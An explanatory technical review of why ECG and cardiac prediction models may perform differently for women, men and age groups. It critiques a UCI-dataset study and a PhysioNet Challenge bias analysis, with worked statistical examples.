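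A network can infer sex and age from an ECG, so leaving them out of its inputs does not stop it from using them. In *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (2020), Strodthoff, Wagner and colleagues used PTB-XL recordings to estimate age with an average error of about seven years and sex with an AUROC of about 0.92. Karabayir and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.947 for sex on the Wake Forest archive. Their network also ranked ECGs from 0 (most typically female) to 1 (most typically male), and the sexes' average ranks were closer at older ages. Women averaged 0.20 and men 0.76 before the age of 30, compared with 0.30 and 0.70 from 60 onwards.

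### Why training favours the larger group

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the average loss for a whole population as a sum over its groups. The same holds for the average that training lowers:

average loss = sum of (group's share × group's average loss).

If men make up 90% of the training data, the average loss is 0.9 × men's loss + 0.1 × women's loss. A change that lowers men's loss by 0.01 and raises women's by 0.08 still lowers the average, because the men's term falls by 0.009 while the women's term rises by 0.008.

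Suppose a model detects thickened heart muscle from ECG voltage alone, using one cut-off for everybody. In men, the voltage averages 1.6 mV without the disease and 2.4 mV with it. In women, both averages are 0.4 mV lower, which exaggerates the real difference between the sexes. Voltages form a bell curve around each average with a standard deviation of 0.4 mV, and half of each sex has the disease. The loss is the share of patients the model misclassifies.

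| Cut-off | Men misclassified | Women misclassified | Average, 90% men | Average, 50% men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 mV | 26% | 16% | 25% | 21% |
| 1.8 mV | 19% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 2.0 mV | 16% | 26% | 17% | 21% |

When 90% of the patients are men, the best of these cut-offs is 2.0 mV (the exact optimum is about 1.97 mV), which is also ideal for men. At 2.0 mV, the model misses half of the women with the disease but wrongly flags only 2% of the women without it.

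Training on equal numbers of men and women moves the best single cut-off to 1.8 mV. Women's error drops from 26% to 19%, but men's rises from 16% to 19%. A model that used 2.0 mV for men and 1.6 mV for women would misclassify only 16% of each, whatever the mix of patients. A neural network could make a similar adjustment, since it can infer sex from the tracing, but it would need enough women in its training data to learn the right cut-off for them.

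### Three parts of a group's error

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, give a general way to separate these causes. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size, training a model on each, and comparing what the models predict for one patient. A group's error then has three parts:

- Bias is the error that arises when the models' typical prediction differs from the best one possible with that input. It is large when the model is too simple for the group, like a single cut-off for both sexes.
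- Variance is the error from individual models straying from the typical prediction. It is large when the group has too few examples, so that the result depends on which patients happened to be in the training set.
- Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make, because the input does not reveal the disease.

The gap in error between two groups is the difference in noise, plus the difference in bias, plus the difference in variance. For yes-or-no predictions these terms are weighted, because a model can be right by departing from a typical prediction that is wrong. In the voltage example, 16 of the women's 26 percentage points of error would remain with the best cut-off for women. The other 10 come from using one cut-off for both sexes.

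Noise may well be higher for women when an ECG is used to detect a heart attack. Vitali and colleagues studied 841 patients with heart attacks at a hospital in Ferrara, Italy, and found that the first ECG was normal in 15% of the women and 9% of the men. A model that read only that ECG would have less information to work with in women. However, the women were typically eight years older, arrived later, and were more likely to have no significant narrowing of the arteries (29% against 9%), so the difference may reflect the kind of heart attack rather than sex itself. Cardiologists also decided which ECGs were normal, and a network may detect signs in them that a cardiologist can't see.

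*Characterizing acute ischemia via ECG* found that when the heart muscle was short of blood, men's ST segments shifted faster and further than women's. The paper describes the shortage of blood as comparable in the two sexes but then suggests that it may have been less extensive in women, so it remains unclear whether the same shortage produces smaller ECG changes in women.

Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, a model can equalize the groups' errors only by using new information or by making worse predictions than its input allows. For a suspected heart attack, the new information could be a blood test.

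Their experiments, none of which used ECGs, show how much a larger training set can help. A model that used US census records to predict who earned over $50,000 missed 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men. Raising the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut the gap in miss rates by 40%. The team estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in the miss rate and 8 in the false alarm rate.

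They also predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 71%. A group's share of the data is thus a poor guide to its error when groups differ in other ways, although chance also affects the results of small groups more.

### The learning curve

A learning curve shows how error falls as the training set grows. Chen and colleagues use a common form of it for each group:

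error = a·n^(−b) + d.

Here n is the number of training patients from the group, a sets the size of the part that shrinks, b sets how fast it shrinks, and d is the floor. The floor contains the noise and whatever bias would remain with unlimited data, so adding patients reduces only the first term.

If a = 2 and b = 0.5, the first term is 2 divided by the square root of n. With 10,000 men and 400 women in the training set, that term is 2% for men and 10% for women. If both floors are 10%, the errors are 12% and 20%. Increasing the number of women to 1,600 would lower their error to 15%, and increasing it to 10,000 would lower it to 12%, the same as the men's.

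Now suppose the error floor for women is 16%. The model's error on women starts at 26% and falls to 18% with 10,000 women in the training data. A six-point gap remains that recruiting more women cannot close.

Researchers cannot tell from a gap measured at one training-set size whether a group has too little data or a high floor, meaning error that would remain however many patients were added. They have to train on several sizes and see whether the gap is still shrinking. Even then the floor is hard to estimate, because at the sizes available to researchers, most of the error is usually the part that shrinks with more data. The formula relating error to the number of patients also holds only above some minimum number.

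The curve has another weakness, which is that it counts only the group's own patients. Rolf and colleagues add a term for everyone in the training set. In simplified letters, their version is

error = a·n_g^(−b) + c·N^(−q) + d,

where n_g is the number of patients from the group and N is the total. If men's ECGs teach a model as much about women as women's own ECGs do, a is zero and the sex balance doesn't matter. If they teach it nothing, c is zero. Most tasks probably fall somewhere in between. In early experiments, Chen and colleagues found that giving each group its own model raised the error for both, because neither model could learn from the other group's data. Studies that train on one sex only, covered in a later section, are a direct way to see how much carries over.

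### When the labels are wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that the labels are correct, and Chen and colleagues expressly leave historical bias in labels out of their analysis. Label bias is a separate problem from a shortage of patients. Lawal, Paton and colleagues (2026) therefore record label bias and sampling bias under different headings in *Mapping Algorithmic Bias in AI-Powered Electrocardiogram Interpretation Across the AI Life Cycle*, a plan for a review of 38 studies.

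Mihan and colleagues noted that doctors miss or delay the diagnosis of heart disease more often in women. *Sex-related differences in cardiovascular physiology and pathology* suggests that sex differences in the ST segment and T wave could help explain why women's ischaemic heart disease, caused by poor blood supply to the heart muscle, is often diagnosed late. If so, the wrong labels from missed diagnoses are concentrated among women whose ECGs look close to normal, and a network trained on those labels learns that such ECGs belong to healthy people.

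Even when doctors miss cases at random, the missed diagnoses distort a model's risk estimates. Suppose doctors find 90% of the cases in men but only 70% in women, and a man and a woman each have a true risk of 20%. The recorded disease rate will be 18% for patients like him and 14% for patients like her, and a well-trained model will reproduce those rates. If the hospital orders an echocardiogram when the predicted risk is at least 15%, only the man gets the scan. Training on ten times as many women with the same kind of label would only make the 14% estimate more precise.

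Labels taken from prescriptions or procedures can also be wrong. *Women receive less active medical treatment than men* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a review led by the University of St Andrews that found a persistent difference in the treatment offered to women and men with comparable conditions. This is a difference in treatment rather than diagnosis, but it would distort any label that used treatment to identify who was ill.

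The solution is to test patients for the disease whether or not a doctor suspected it. This can be expensive because a study would have to scan many people who turn out to be healthy.

### Age and sex as shortcuts

A network may also lower its loss by detecting a patient's age or sex instead of the disease. This can happen when patients with the disease (cases) differ in age or sex from those without it (controls).

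The best-documented example involves atrial fibrillation, which often comes and goes. In 2019, Attia and colleagues published a network that estimated from an ECG with a normal rhythm whether the patient had atrial fibrillation at other times. Dupulthys, Dujardin and colleagues (2023), in *Single-lead electrocardiogram Artificial Intelligence model with risk factors detects atrial fibrillation*, point out that the controls in that network's test set were on average 13.3 years younger than the cases. A network that had learned only to estimate age would therefore have done fairly well on that test set.

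To measure the effect, Dupulthys and colleagues selected patients in a similar way from a Belgian hospital's records. The median age in their test set was 76 for cases and 57 for controls. A network reading 12-lead ECGs reached an AUROC of 0.84. A simpler model reached 0.86 without any ECG. It used 17 facts about each patient, such as age, sex and past illnesses, and age was its most important input.

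The team then built a second dataset by matching each of 13,479 ECGs from cases with four from controls of the same sex and age, so that models could not use either trait to tell cases from controls. On the matched test patients, the network's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.76, while the AUROC of the model without ECGs fell from 0.86 to 0.65.

The original network's score dropped to 0.76 on the matched test mainly because the age gap had inflated its earlier score. A network trained on the matched data also scored 0.76 on that test, so training on unmatched patients had not stopped the original network from picking up signs of the disease. But using age as a shortcut can still cause harm once a hospital sets a threshold. According to Dupulthys and colleagues, the 2019 model misses a larger share of the younger patients with atrial fibrillation and wrongly flags a larger share of the older ones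 without it.

Testing a model on people of nearly the same age can also expose the shortcut. A model by Hygrell and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.80 among people aged 65 and over, but 0.62 in two studies of people aged 75 and 76. The populations also differed in other ways, so the narrower age range may not account for the whole drop.

Matching gave cases and controls the same sex ratio, but it did not correct the shortage of women, because men were still 61% of both groups in the training data. Matching on age also discards useful information, because atrial fibrillation is more common in older people. Scores from a model trained on matched data need recalibrating before anyone can read them as risks.

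Sex can work as a shortcut in the same way. If most of the cases are men and most of the controls are women, a network can reduce its loss by giving every woman a lower score, including women who are ill.

### What more data should do in each case

These explanations predict different results when researchers add women or older patients to the training data.

| Cause of the errors | Effect of adding patients from the scarce group | Other repair |
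|---|---|---|
| Model too simple | Their error falls, but other patients' error rises | A more flexible model |
| Too few examples | Their error falls, quickly at first, and other patients lose little or nothing | None needed |
| ECG does not reveal the disease | Little or no change | Another test alongside the ECG |
| Labels wrong more often for the group | Closer agreement with the records, but the missed cases stay missed | Testing everyone for the disease |
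| Age or sex used as a shortcut | Depends on whether the new patients have the disease | Matched controls |

The last row matters most for older patients. If the cases in a dataset are older than the controls, adding older people without the disease weakens the link between age and disease. Adding the same number of older people with the disease raises the share of older patients equally but strengthens that link.

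If a model improves for women after more women are added to its training data, that does not prove they had been too scarce, because a simple model would also improve for them. Men's results help to distinguish a shortage of women from the effect of a simple model, provided the researchers added women without removing men. Many experiments keep the total number of patients fixed and replace men with women, so men's error can rise simply because the model has fewer men to learn from.

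If adding women to the training data doesn't reduce the model's errors on women, the disease may not show in their ECGs or the labels may be wrong. A test set in which every patient had an echocardiogram, regardless of symptoms, would help distinguish these explanations. If the gap in errors between women and men narrows as women are added but levels off above zero, the cause could be both a shortage of examples and a higher minimum error for women that more examples would not remove.

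## Errors for women in two small UCI heart datasets

In *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024) tested whether balancing the training data helps women. They rebuilt published models on two small public datasets, compared the errors for women and men, and tried several ways to reduce the difference. They concluded that the models miss disease more often in women and that the remedies failed to fix this. The evidence for both conclusions is weaker than the paper's P values suggest. The models also used tables of patient data, such as age and blood tests, not ECG traces.

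### The two datasets

The first dataset is *Heart Failure Clinical Records* (2020), from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection hosted by the University of California, Irvine. Its 299 patients all had a weak left ventricle and advanced heart failure, and attended two hospitals in Faisalabad, Pakistan, in 2015 (Chicco and Jurman, 2020, *Machine learning can predict survival of patients with heart failure*). The task is to predict who died during follow-up, so a false negative is a patient who died but was predicted to survive. In total, 34 of the 105 women and 62 of the 194 men died, or 32% of each group.

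Women are 35% of these patients, but that need not be a shortage, because a weak left ventricle is more common in men.

The second dataset is for detecting coronary artery disease. Straw and colleagues call it UCI's Cleveland dataset, but they cite a "comprehensive" heart disease file on another site, IEEE DataPort. The training sets held 522 patients, or 70% of the total, so the whole file had about 746, whereas the Cleveland dataset alone has about 300. The published accuracies for women, men and everyone together imply that roughly a quarter of the patients were women.

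For each dataset, the team trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees that each classify a patient through a series of yes-or-no questions. The team trained each model on 70% of the patients, tested it on the other 30%, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The decision threshold was always 0.5.

### The gap on the original data

In the coronary dataset, the models were about equally accurate for women (85.5%) and men (85.8%), but they missed 24.9% of the women with the disease and only 13.2% of the men. Accuracy was still similar because the models wrongly flagged a smaller share of healthy women than healthy men, by 3.9 percentage points. In the heart failure dataset, the models missed 36.0% of the women who died and 28.5% of the men. Their accuracy was 83.2% for women and 84.8% for men.

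A difference in prevalence could produce the coronary pattern even if the data included enough women. If half of the men in the dataset had coronary disease, the published error rates imply that about 24% of the women did. With that difference, a model that uses one threshold for everyone will tend to miss a larger share of ill patients among women than among men, and wrongly flag a smaller share of healthy ones, as the invented hospital's model did after calibration.

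AUROC normally shows whether a model ranks women less well, but the study's figures can't, because the team seems to have calculated them from the models' yes-or-no answers instead of their scores. The published gap between men and women in the coronary dataset, 3.86 points, is exactly what comes from averaging sensitivity and specificity at the 0.5 threshold, and the heart failure figure fits the same formula. It remains unknown whether a lower threshold for women would have closed the gap.

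Prevalence can't explain the heart failure gap, because women and men died at the same rate. Two of the best predictors of death, ejection fraction and age, differed less between the women who died and those who survived than between the same two groups of men. Men who died had a mean ejection fraction of 31.2%, compared with 39.4% for men who survived. For women the figures were 37.5% and 41.9%. Men who died were also about eight years older than male survivors, while the difference among women was under four years. If these patterns hold in other patients, some of the women's extra errors would remain no matter how many women the dataset included. But only 34 women died, so the patterns could easily be due to chance.

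Straw and colleagues repeated the analysis with four sets of inputs: all features, all features except sex, only blood tests and similar measurements, and only clinical features. Women's miss rate was higher than men's with all four sets, by 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points in heart failure and 10.8 to 12.5 points in coronary disease. Leaving out sex halved the gap in heart failure but slightly widened it in coronary disease.

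### A hundred splits of the same patients

The team reports that the heart failure gap is statistically significant, with P below 0.01. They calculated this figure as if the 100 runs were independent, but the runs were not, because each one reshuffled the same 299 patients.

Only 34 women in the dataset died, so a 30% test set holds about ten of them, and a single woman moves the miss rate by ten points. The rate therefore swings widely from one split to the next. Its standard deviation across runs was 16.7 points for women and 10.4 for men. Combining the two gives the spread of the gap in a single split:

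√(16.7² + 10.4²) = 19.7 points.

Dividing by the square root of the number of runs gives the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in an average, if the runs are independent:

19.7 / √100 = 2.0 points.

The gap of 7.5 points looks significant because it is nearly four times the standard error. But the same calculation would shrink the standard error to 0.2 points after 10,000 runs, without adding any patients. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) warn in *Model validation in machine learning* that repeating the split "creates neither new patients nor representativeness". It only measures how much the result depends on how the data are split.

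A common correction, by Nadeau and Bengio, allows for the overlap between runs. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) uses it in an audit of models for Parkinson's disease. It replaces the division by √100 with a term that depends on the sizes of the test and training sets:

19.7 × √(1/100 + 30/70) = 13.0 points.

With this standard error, the 95% confidence interval for the heart failure gap runs from 18 points worse for men to 33 points worse for women. Even 10,000 runs would lower the standard error only to 12.9. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) found the same limit in an experiment with image-reading networks, where adding splits raised the corrected test's power only up to a level set by the data.

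The correction is approximate, but a simpler calculation gives a similar result. If a model had made one prediction for each of the 34 women and 62 men who died, missing 36.0% of the women would mean missing about 12. At the men's rate, it would have missed about 10 women. The difference is two or three women, and the standard error of the gap between the two rates would be about 10 percentage points.

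The evidence for the coronary gap is stronger. The same correction gives a gap of 11.7 points with a standard error of 7.8, so the interval runs from 4 points worse for men to 27 points worse for women. A real gap is more likely than not, but the data are also consistent with no gap.

Straw and colleagues also stress that women's miss rate was significantly higher in 13 of 16 heart failure experiments, which paired each of the four sets of inputs with each of four training sets. All 16 experiments use the same 34 deaths among women, so their results are not independent.

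### Artificial women

To balance the sexes in the data, the team used SMOTE, a method that creates artificial records by blending a real patient's values with those of a similar patient. They also trained separate models on women and on men. The table shows the share of patients with the outcome that each model missed when given all the inputs.

| Training data | Heart failure: women missed | Heart failure: men missed | Coronary: women missed | Coronary: men missed |
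|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.0% | 28.5% | 24.9% | 13.2% |
| Balanced with artificial women | 85.3% | 67.4% | 4.8% | 12.5% |
| Women only | 74.0% | 66.6% | 4.0% | 23.0% |
| Men only | 78.7% | 64.7% | 22.3% | 12.2% |

Balancing appears to have made results much worse in one dataset and much better in the other. Straw and colleagues suggest that the two diseases may differ, or that women and men have conflicting signs of disease that make a model trained on both sexes less accurate.

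Neither suggestion explains the results for men in the heart failure dataset. The men-only models were trained on 136 men, about as many as the original models, with no data from women to interfere. They still missed 64.7% of the men who died, compared with 28.5% for the original models, so something other than the sex balance must have changed.

The most likely candidate is follow-up time, the number of days the hospital tracked each patient. The UCI file lists it as an input, but it reveals much about whether a patient died, because follow-up ends early for patients who die. The median was 44.5 days for those who died and 172 for those who survived. A doctor can't know the follow-up time when making a prediction.

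Chicco and Jurman ran their models with and without follow-up time as an input. Without it, their random forest was 74.0% accurate and missed 50.9% of deaths. With it, a simpler model, logistic regression, was 83.8% accurate and missed 21.5%. The original models of Straw and colleagues were 84.2% accurate, close to the result with follow-up time, and their altered models were 75% to 76% accurate, close to the result without it. This suggests that the altered models left out follow-up time, although the paper does not mention removing it. If so, losing that input caused most of the increase in missed deaths for both sexes, and the original gap of 7.5 points comes from models that no hospital could use.

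The test sets changed too. The paper doesn't specify whether the team created artificial records before or after splitting the data, but its results make it fairly clear that the team created them first. In every altered run, the accuracy for all patients is exactly halfway between the accuracy for women and the accuracy for men, so the test sets must have been half female, although the original heart failure file has almost twice as many men as women.

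The error rates point to where the extra women came from. For either sex,

share misclassified = (share who died × false negative rate) + (share who survived × false positive rate).

In the balanced heart failure runs, the models misclassified 26.4% of the men. Since 32% of the men died and the models missed 67.4% of those deaths, the men's false positive rate works out at 7.1%. The women's was 3.9 points lower, at 3.2%. The models misclassified 21.6% of the women and missed 85.3% of those who died. These figures are consistent only if about 22% of the women in the test sets died, but 32% of the real women did. The same calculation on the original runs gives the correct 32%.

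So the test sets almost certainly contained artificial women, which means the team created them before splitting the data. This is a serious flaw because an artificial woman in the test set may be a blend of real women the model has already trained on, and one in the training set may carry information about a real woman in the test set. Either can make a model look better than it is.

Adding artificial women to the data also changes whom the error rates describe. In the heart failure dataset, only about one in ten of the artificial women died, so training on their records would have pushed the models toward predicting survival for women. Predicting survival for every woman in those test sets would have been about 78% accurate, and the balanced models scored 78.4%.

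In the coronary dataset, the shift went the other way. Assuming half of the men had the disease, the share of ill women in the test sets rose from about 24% in the original runs to about 51% in the balanced ones. Many of the ill women the models correctly identified were therefore artificial, so the fall in missed cases among women from 24.9% to 4.8% doesn't show an improvement for real patients. A valid test would have set real women aside first and made artificial ones only from those left in the training set.

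### Adversarial tree boosting

The team also tried a method that changes the training procedure but not the patient data. *Fair Adversarial Gradient Tree Boosting* (Grari, Ruf and colleagues, 2019) extends gradient tree boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. It adds a second model, the adversary, which is trained to predict a patient's sex from the first model's score. Training rewards the first model for predicting the outcome accurately and penalizes it when the adversary predicts sex accurately.

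At each step, the next tree learns from a combined target:

error in predicting the outcome − λ × error signal from the adversary.

The number λ sets the weight given to fairness. When λ is zero, the method is ordinary boosting, and raising it usually lowers accuracy somewhat. To equalize error rates, Grari and colleagues also give the adversary each patient's true outcome, so that it predicts sex among patients with the same outcome. If it does no better than chance, women and men who have the disease receive similar scores, as do women and men who don't, and their error rates are equal as well.

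Straw and colleagues compared this method with ordinary boosting on the original data, averaging the results over ten random splits, each with 20% of patients in the test set.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Gap in false negative rate | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, ordinary | 71.3% | 21 points | 8 points |
| Heart failure, adversarial | 71.2% | 20 points | 8 points |
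| Coronary, ordinary | 86.3% | 28 points | 6 points |
| Coronary, adversarial | 82.9% | 19 points | 6 points |

In the coronary data, the gap between women and men in missed cases shrank by a third, but accuracy fell by 3.4 points. The heart failure gap hardly changed, but it may have been due to chance. The measure is an absolute difference, so runs in which the model misses more men add to the average gap instead of offsetting runs in which it misses more women. A 20% test set holds about seven women and twelve men who died. If a model missed half of the deaths in each sex over the long run, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 19 points in test sets that small. Assuming that the team took the absolute difference in each run before averaging, there was little or no real gap for the adversary to remove.

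Straw and colleagues conclude that the gap "disadvantaged female patients" even after the adversarial training, but an absolute difference doesn't show which sex was disadvantaged. They also report only one result per dataset, so it is unclear whether a higher λ would have narrowed the coronary gap further.

### The authors' caveats and their review of 60 papers

Straw and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets are small and come from similar sources, that neither records race or ethnicity, and that other kinds of model might give different results. They call for larger studies. They also accept that artificial records add no information about women and only make the model give more weight to the women already in the data.

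The study's most important caveat is that it can't determine whether women's outcomes are harder to predict from these measurements, whether women need a more complex model, or whether the training data included too few women. If women's outcomes are harder to predict, it may be impossible to remove the gap, according to the paper. The abstract is much less careful, reporting "sex biases in model error rates" and remedies that were "unable to address the inequities present".

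The coronary result is still a useful warning because, in these data, a model with nearly equal accuracy for both sexes missed almost twice the share of ill women as of ill men. Few developers had looked for such differences. In spring 2022, before running any models, the team searched two databases of medical and scientific literature for machine learning studies that predicted heart failure from blood tests and similar markers. Of the 127 papers they found, 60 met the criteria for full review. Only three of the 60 reported performance differences between women and men, and none examined race or ethnicity. Where the papers reported patients' sex, women were consistently the minority. The review's findings don't depend on the two small datasets or the flawed significance tests, but they cover only this kind of heart failure model and no papers published after May 2022.

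## Sex and age gaps in 56 algorithms from the 2021 PhysioNet Challenge

The two UCI datasets were too small to settle whether models miss more disease in women. The 2021 PhysioNet Challenge, a public competition to diagnose heart conditions from ECGs, had a test set of 36,266 recordings. *Age, sex and race bias in automated arrhythmia detectors* (Perez Alday, Rad and colleagues, 2022) compared how 56 algorithms from the competition performed for women and men and for each decade of age. The algorithms did better for women on some measures and better for men on others, and the trend with age also depended on the measure.

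### The task and the score

The Challenge organizers pooled 131,149 recordings from ten sources on three continents, according to Reyna, Sadr and colleagues in *Issues in the automated classification of multilead ECGs using heterogeneous labels*. They released 88,253 recordings for training, including those in PTB-XL, and kept the rest for validation and testing. PhysioNet's *Will Two Do?* (2021), the competition's official page, says the test data will never be released, so that nobody can tune an algorithm to it.

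Women supplied about 45% of the training recordings and 46% or 47% of those in each test source. The average age in every large source was around 60. Women were only slightly outnumbered, so the Challenge can't show how a severe shortage of women's recordings would affect the algorithms.

A recording could have several diagnoses, and an algorithm had to identify all that applied from a list of 30. Perez Alday and colleagues used the two-lead version of the task, which includes only limb leads. It omits the chest leads, where many of the sex differences in the ECG appear. Almost every algorithm scored about as well overall with two leads as with twelve, but the gap between women and men could still differ between the two versions.

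The organizers designed their own measure, the Challenge Score, because some mistakes are more dangerous than others. Cardiologists set the credit for each possible confusion. Mistaking atrial fibrillation for atrial flutter, a related rhythm disorder, earns 0.5. Mistaking it for sinus rhythm, the heart's normal rhythm, earns 0.2. The scoring program divides a recording's credit by the number of different diagnoses in the label and the answer combined, so that recordings with long lists don't dominate. It then rescales the total:

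Challenge Score = (credit earned − credit for always answering "sinus rhythm") / (credit for perfect answers − credit for always answering "sinus rhythm").

A perfect algorithm gets 1 and one that always answers "sinus rhythm" gets 0. Scores below zero are possible.

Recording-wise accuracy is the share of recordings an algorithm classifies correctly. Among 13 algorithms that teams updated or wrote after the competition, it ranged from 1% to 35% on two leads, although several had an AUROC around 0.9. Accuracies this low suggest that a recording counted as correct only if the algorithm got the whole list of diagnoses right. The algorithm from the team Revenger had the highest accuracy but came eleventh on the Challenge Score, with 0.35. The team skylark's algorithm had a higher Challenge Score, 0.39, but an accuracy of 3%.

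### Results by sex and age

Perez Alday and colleagues used five measures. Two of them need a definition. Precision is another name for the positive predictive value, and recall is another name for sensitivity. The F-measure combines them at one threshold:

F-measure = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The precision-recall area, or AUPRC, averages precision over all thresholds. The table gives the results on the test set.

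| Measure | Women compared with men | Change per decade of age |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Similar | 1% lower |
| Recording-wise accuracy | 20% higher | 12% lower |
| Challenge Score | 12% lower | 1% higher |
| F-measure | Similar | Higher, but not statistically significant |
| AUPRC | Similar | Higher, but not statistically significant |

The percentages are almost certainly relative, because a fall of 12 percentage points per decade would bring even the best of these algorithms to zero accuracy within three decades. A relative fall of 12% per decade would take an algorithm from 25% accuracy at age 40 to 15% at age 80. AUROC falls much less with age, equivalent to a drop from 0.90 to 0.86 over the same 40 years.

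### How the measures can disagree

One possible explanation is that women's recordings were more often normal and had fewer diagnoses each. Suppose an algorithm reads 100 recordings from women and 100 from men and performs equally well for both sexes on each type of recording.

| Type of recording | Women | Men | Algorithm's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60 | 50 | Right in 80%, false alarm in 20% |
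| One diagnosis | 30 | 30 | Right in 70%, no credit in 30% |
| Two diagnoses | 10 | 20 | Always finds just one of the two |

The algorithm gets the complete answer right for 69 women (48 + 21) and 61 men (40 + 21), so its accuracy is 69% for women and 61% for men.

Now apply a simplified Challenge Score, without the partial credit for similar diagnoses. Finding one of two diagnoses earns half a point, which brings the total to 74 for women and 71 for men. Always answering "normal" would earn 60 points for women and 50 for men. The scores are

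women: (74 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.35

men: (71 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.42.

The algorithm reads women's and men's ECGs equally well, but its accuracy is 13% higher for women and its Challenge Score is 17% lower. Accuracy is higher because women have more normal recordings, which are easier to get completely right than recordings with two diagnoses. The Challenge Score is lower because a false alarm on a normal recording loses a full point in either group, and women have more of these recordings and fewer points to gain beyond the "always normal" baseline.

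The example works for age too. If the first column stands for younger patients and the second for older ones, accuracy falls with age and the Challenge Score rises, as in the real results.

Data from Brazil make this explanation plausible. *Prevalence of electrocardiographic abnormalities in primary care patients* (dos Santos, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) reports on 264,324 patients. ECGs were normal in 81% of women and 71% of men aged 20 to 39, and in 29% of women and 24% of men aged 80 and over. But these patients were not in the Challenge, and the abstract by Perez Alday and colleagues doesn't offer this explanation or give the number of diagnoses per recording for each sex.

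Accuracy on the test set differed by 39% between racial groups, with Asian patients highest and Black patients lowest, while the other four measures were similar across groups. One of the four test sources was Chinese, and Reyna and colleagues note that it had fewer kinds of diagnosis than the others. That may have made its recordings easier to get completely right.

F-measure and AUPRC rise with age for a related reason, which is that both depend on how common the disease is. A model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has an F-measure of 0.44 where 10% of patients have the disease and 0.62 where 20% do. If sensitivity and specificity both dropped to 78% in the second group, the F-measure would still be 0.59. Older patients have more heart disease, so a model can have a higher F-measure for them while being worse at telling the sick from the healthy.

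McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove the corresponding result for the two areas. If the threshold is set at each diseased patient's score in turn, then

AUROC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (share without the disease) × average of (false positive rate / share flagged).

Only the second formula includes prevalence. McDermott and colleagues also simulated two groups, one with a prevalence of 5% and the other 1%. Choosing model changes by their effect on overall AUPRC favoured the 5% group, and in one version of the experiment it lowered the AUROC of the 1% group. A developer who picks the ECG model with the highest AUPRC could therefore favour older patients unintentionally.

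The same split appears in a model for a single disease. *Generalizable and robust deep learning algorithm for atrial fibrillation diagnosis* reports results by age for 1,825 recordings. The AUROC fell from 0.99 for patients aged 60 or under to 0.95 for those over 75, while the F-measure rose from 0.72 to 0.83.

Of the five measures, AUROC is the best guide to whether a model performs worse on one group's ECGs, because it isn't affected by the share of patients with a diagnosis. AUROC differed little between women and men and declined slightly with age. Other models show a similar pattern. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, AUROC was 0.801 for women and 0.778 for men, but fell from 0.773 in patients under 65 to 0.732 in those 80 and over. The oldest group had more than 11,000 members, so the fall is unlikely to be due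 to chance.

A single AUROC for 30 conditions can also hide a large gap in one of them. None of the five measures, including AUROC, gives the share of ill women an algorithm misses.

A better comparison would first give both groups the same mix of recordings. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, propose doing this by reweighting the test patients. In the invented example, each of the men's normal recordings would count as 1.2 recordings, and each of their recordings with two diagnoses as 0.5. Men's accuracy would then be 69% and their score 0.35, the same as women's.

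Any gap that remained in the real data after such weighting would be hard to interpret. Pfohl and colleagues find that matching groups on their diagnoses removes the whole gap only if the disease looks the same in both groups and the model doesn't use group membership. Women's and men's ECGs differ, and the Challenge algorithms could use each patient's recorded age and sex. Only the organizers could run this check on the test set, but anyone could count the diagnoses per recording by sex in the public training data.

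### What a comparison of 56 algorithms can show

A gap across 56 algorithms suggests a shared cause, such as the training data, the labels or the test patients, whereas a gap in one algorithm might come from its design. This is the study's main advantage over testing a single model, although the designs were not very diverse. Of the 39 algorithms that met all the competition's rules, 35 used deep learning, and many were variants of one type of network.

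The 56 results are not independent, because every algorithm was tested on the same recordings. If the women in this test set had simpler ECGs than women elsewhere, all 56 accuracy figures for women would be higher. The team's tests appear to treat each algorithm as one observation. If so, a small P value means that the gap would probably recur with other algorithms on these patients. It is much weaker evidence of a gap in other patients, just as repeated splits of the UCI data could not replace new data.

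The test used for sex, Mann-Whitney, ranks all the scores together and checks whether one group's tend to be higher. It does not pair each algorithm's score for women with its score for men. Because some algorithms were far better than others, an unpaired test can miss a small gap that nearly all of them share. The finding that AUROC was "similar" for both sexes is therefore weaker evidence of equal performance than it appears. The sex gap in the Challenge Score, on the other hand, may be a false positive. Its P value was 0.02, and a standard correction for testing five measures would require a value below 0.01.

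Random error matters less here than in the UCI study, since the test set had about 17,000 recordings from women. A bigger concern is that 54% of the test recordings came from the University of Michigan and another 28% from one undisclosed American institution. With two leads, the median algorithm's Challenge Score was 13% lower at Michigan than on the validation set and 41% lower at the undisclosed institution. Moving an algorithm to another hospital could thus affect its score more than the 12% gap between women and men, and that gap could differ between hospitals.

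The comparison also can't show whether a shortage of women or older patients in the training data caused any of the gaps, because nobody varied their numbers. *Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?* (2026) found very small sex gaps in models that predict heart failure and suggests that a balanced dataset was the likely reason. That explanation fits the similar AUROCs in the Challenge, but it is also untested.

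### Retraining with a penalty on the gaps

Perez Alday and colleagues then retrained one of the top algorithms with a constraint that reduced differences in performance by sex, race and age at once. They report "a modest reduction in performance, with a significant reduction in bias". The abstract doesn't give the size of either change, the constraint's formula or the performance measure it applied to.

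Such methods usually add a term to the loss:

training loss = prediction loss + λ × gap between groups.

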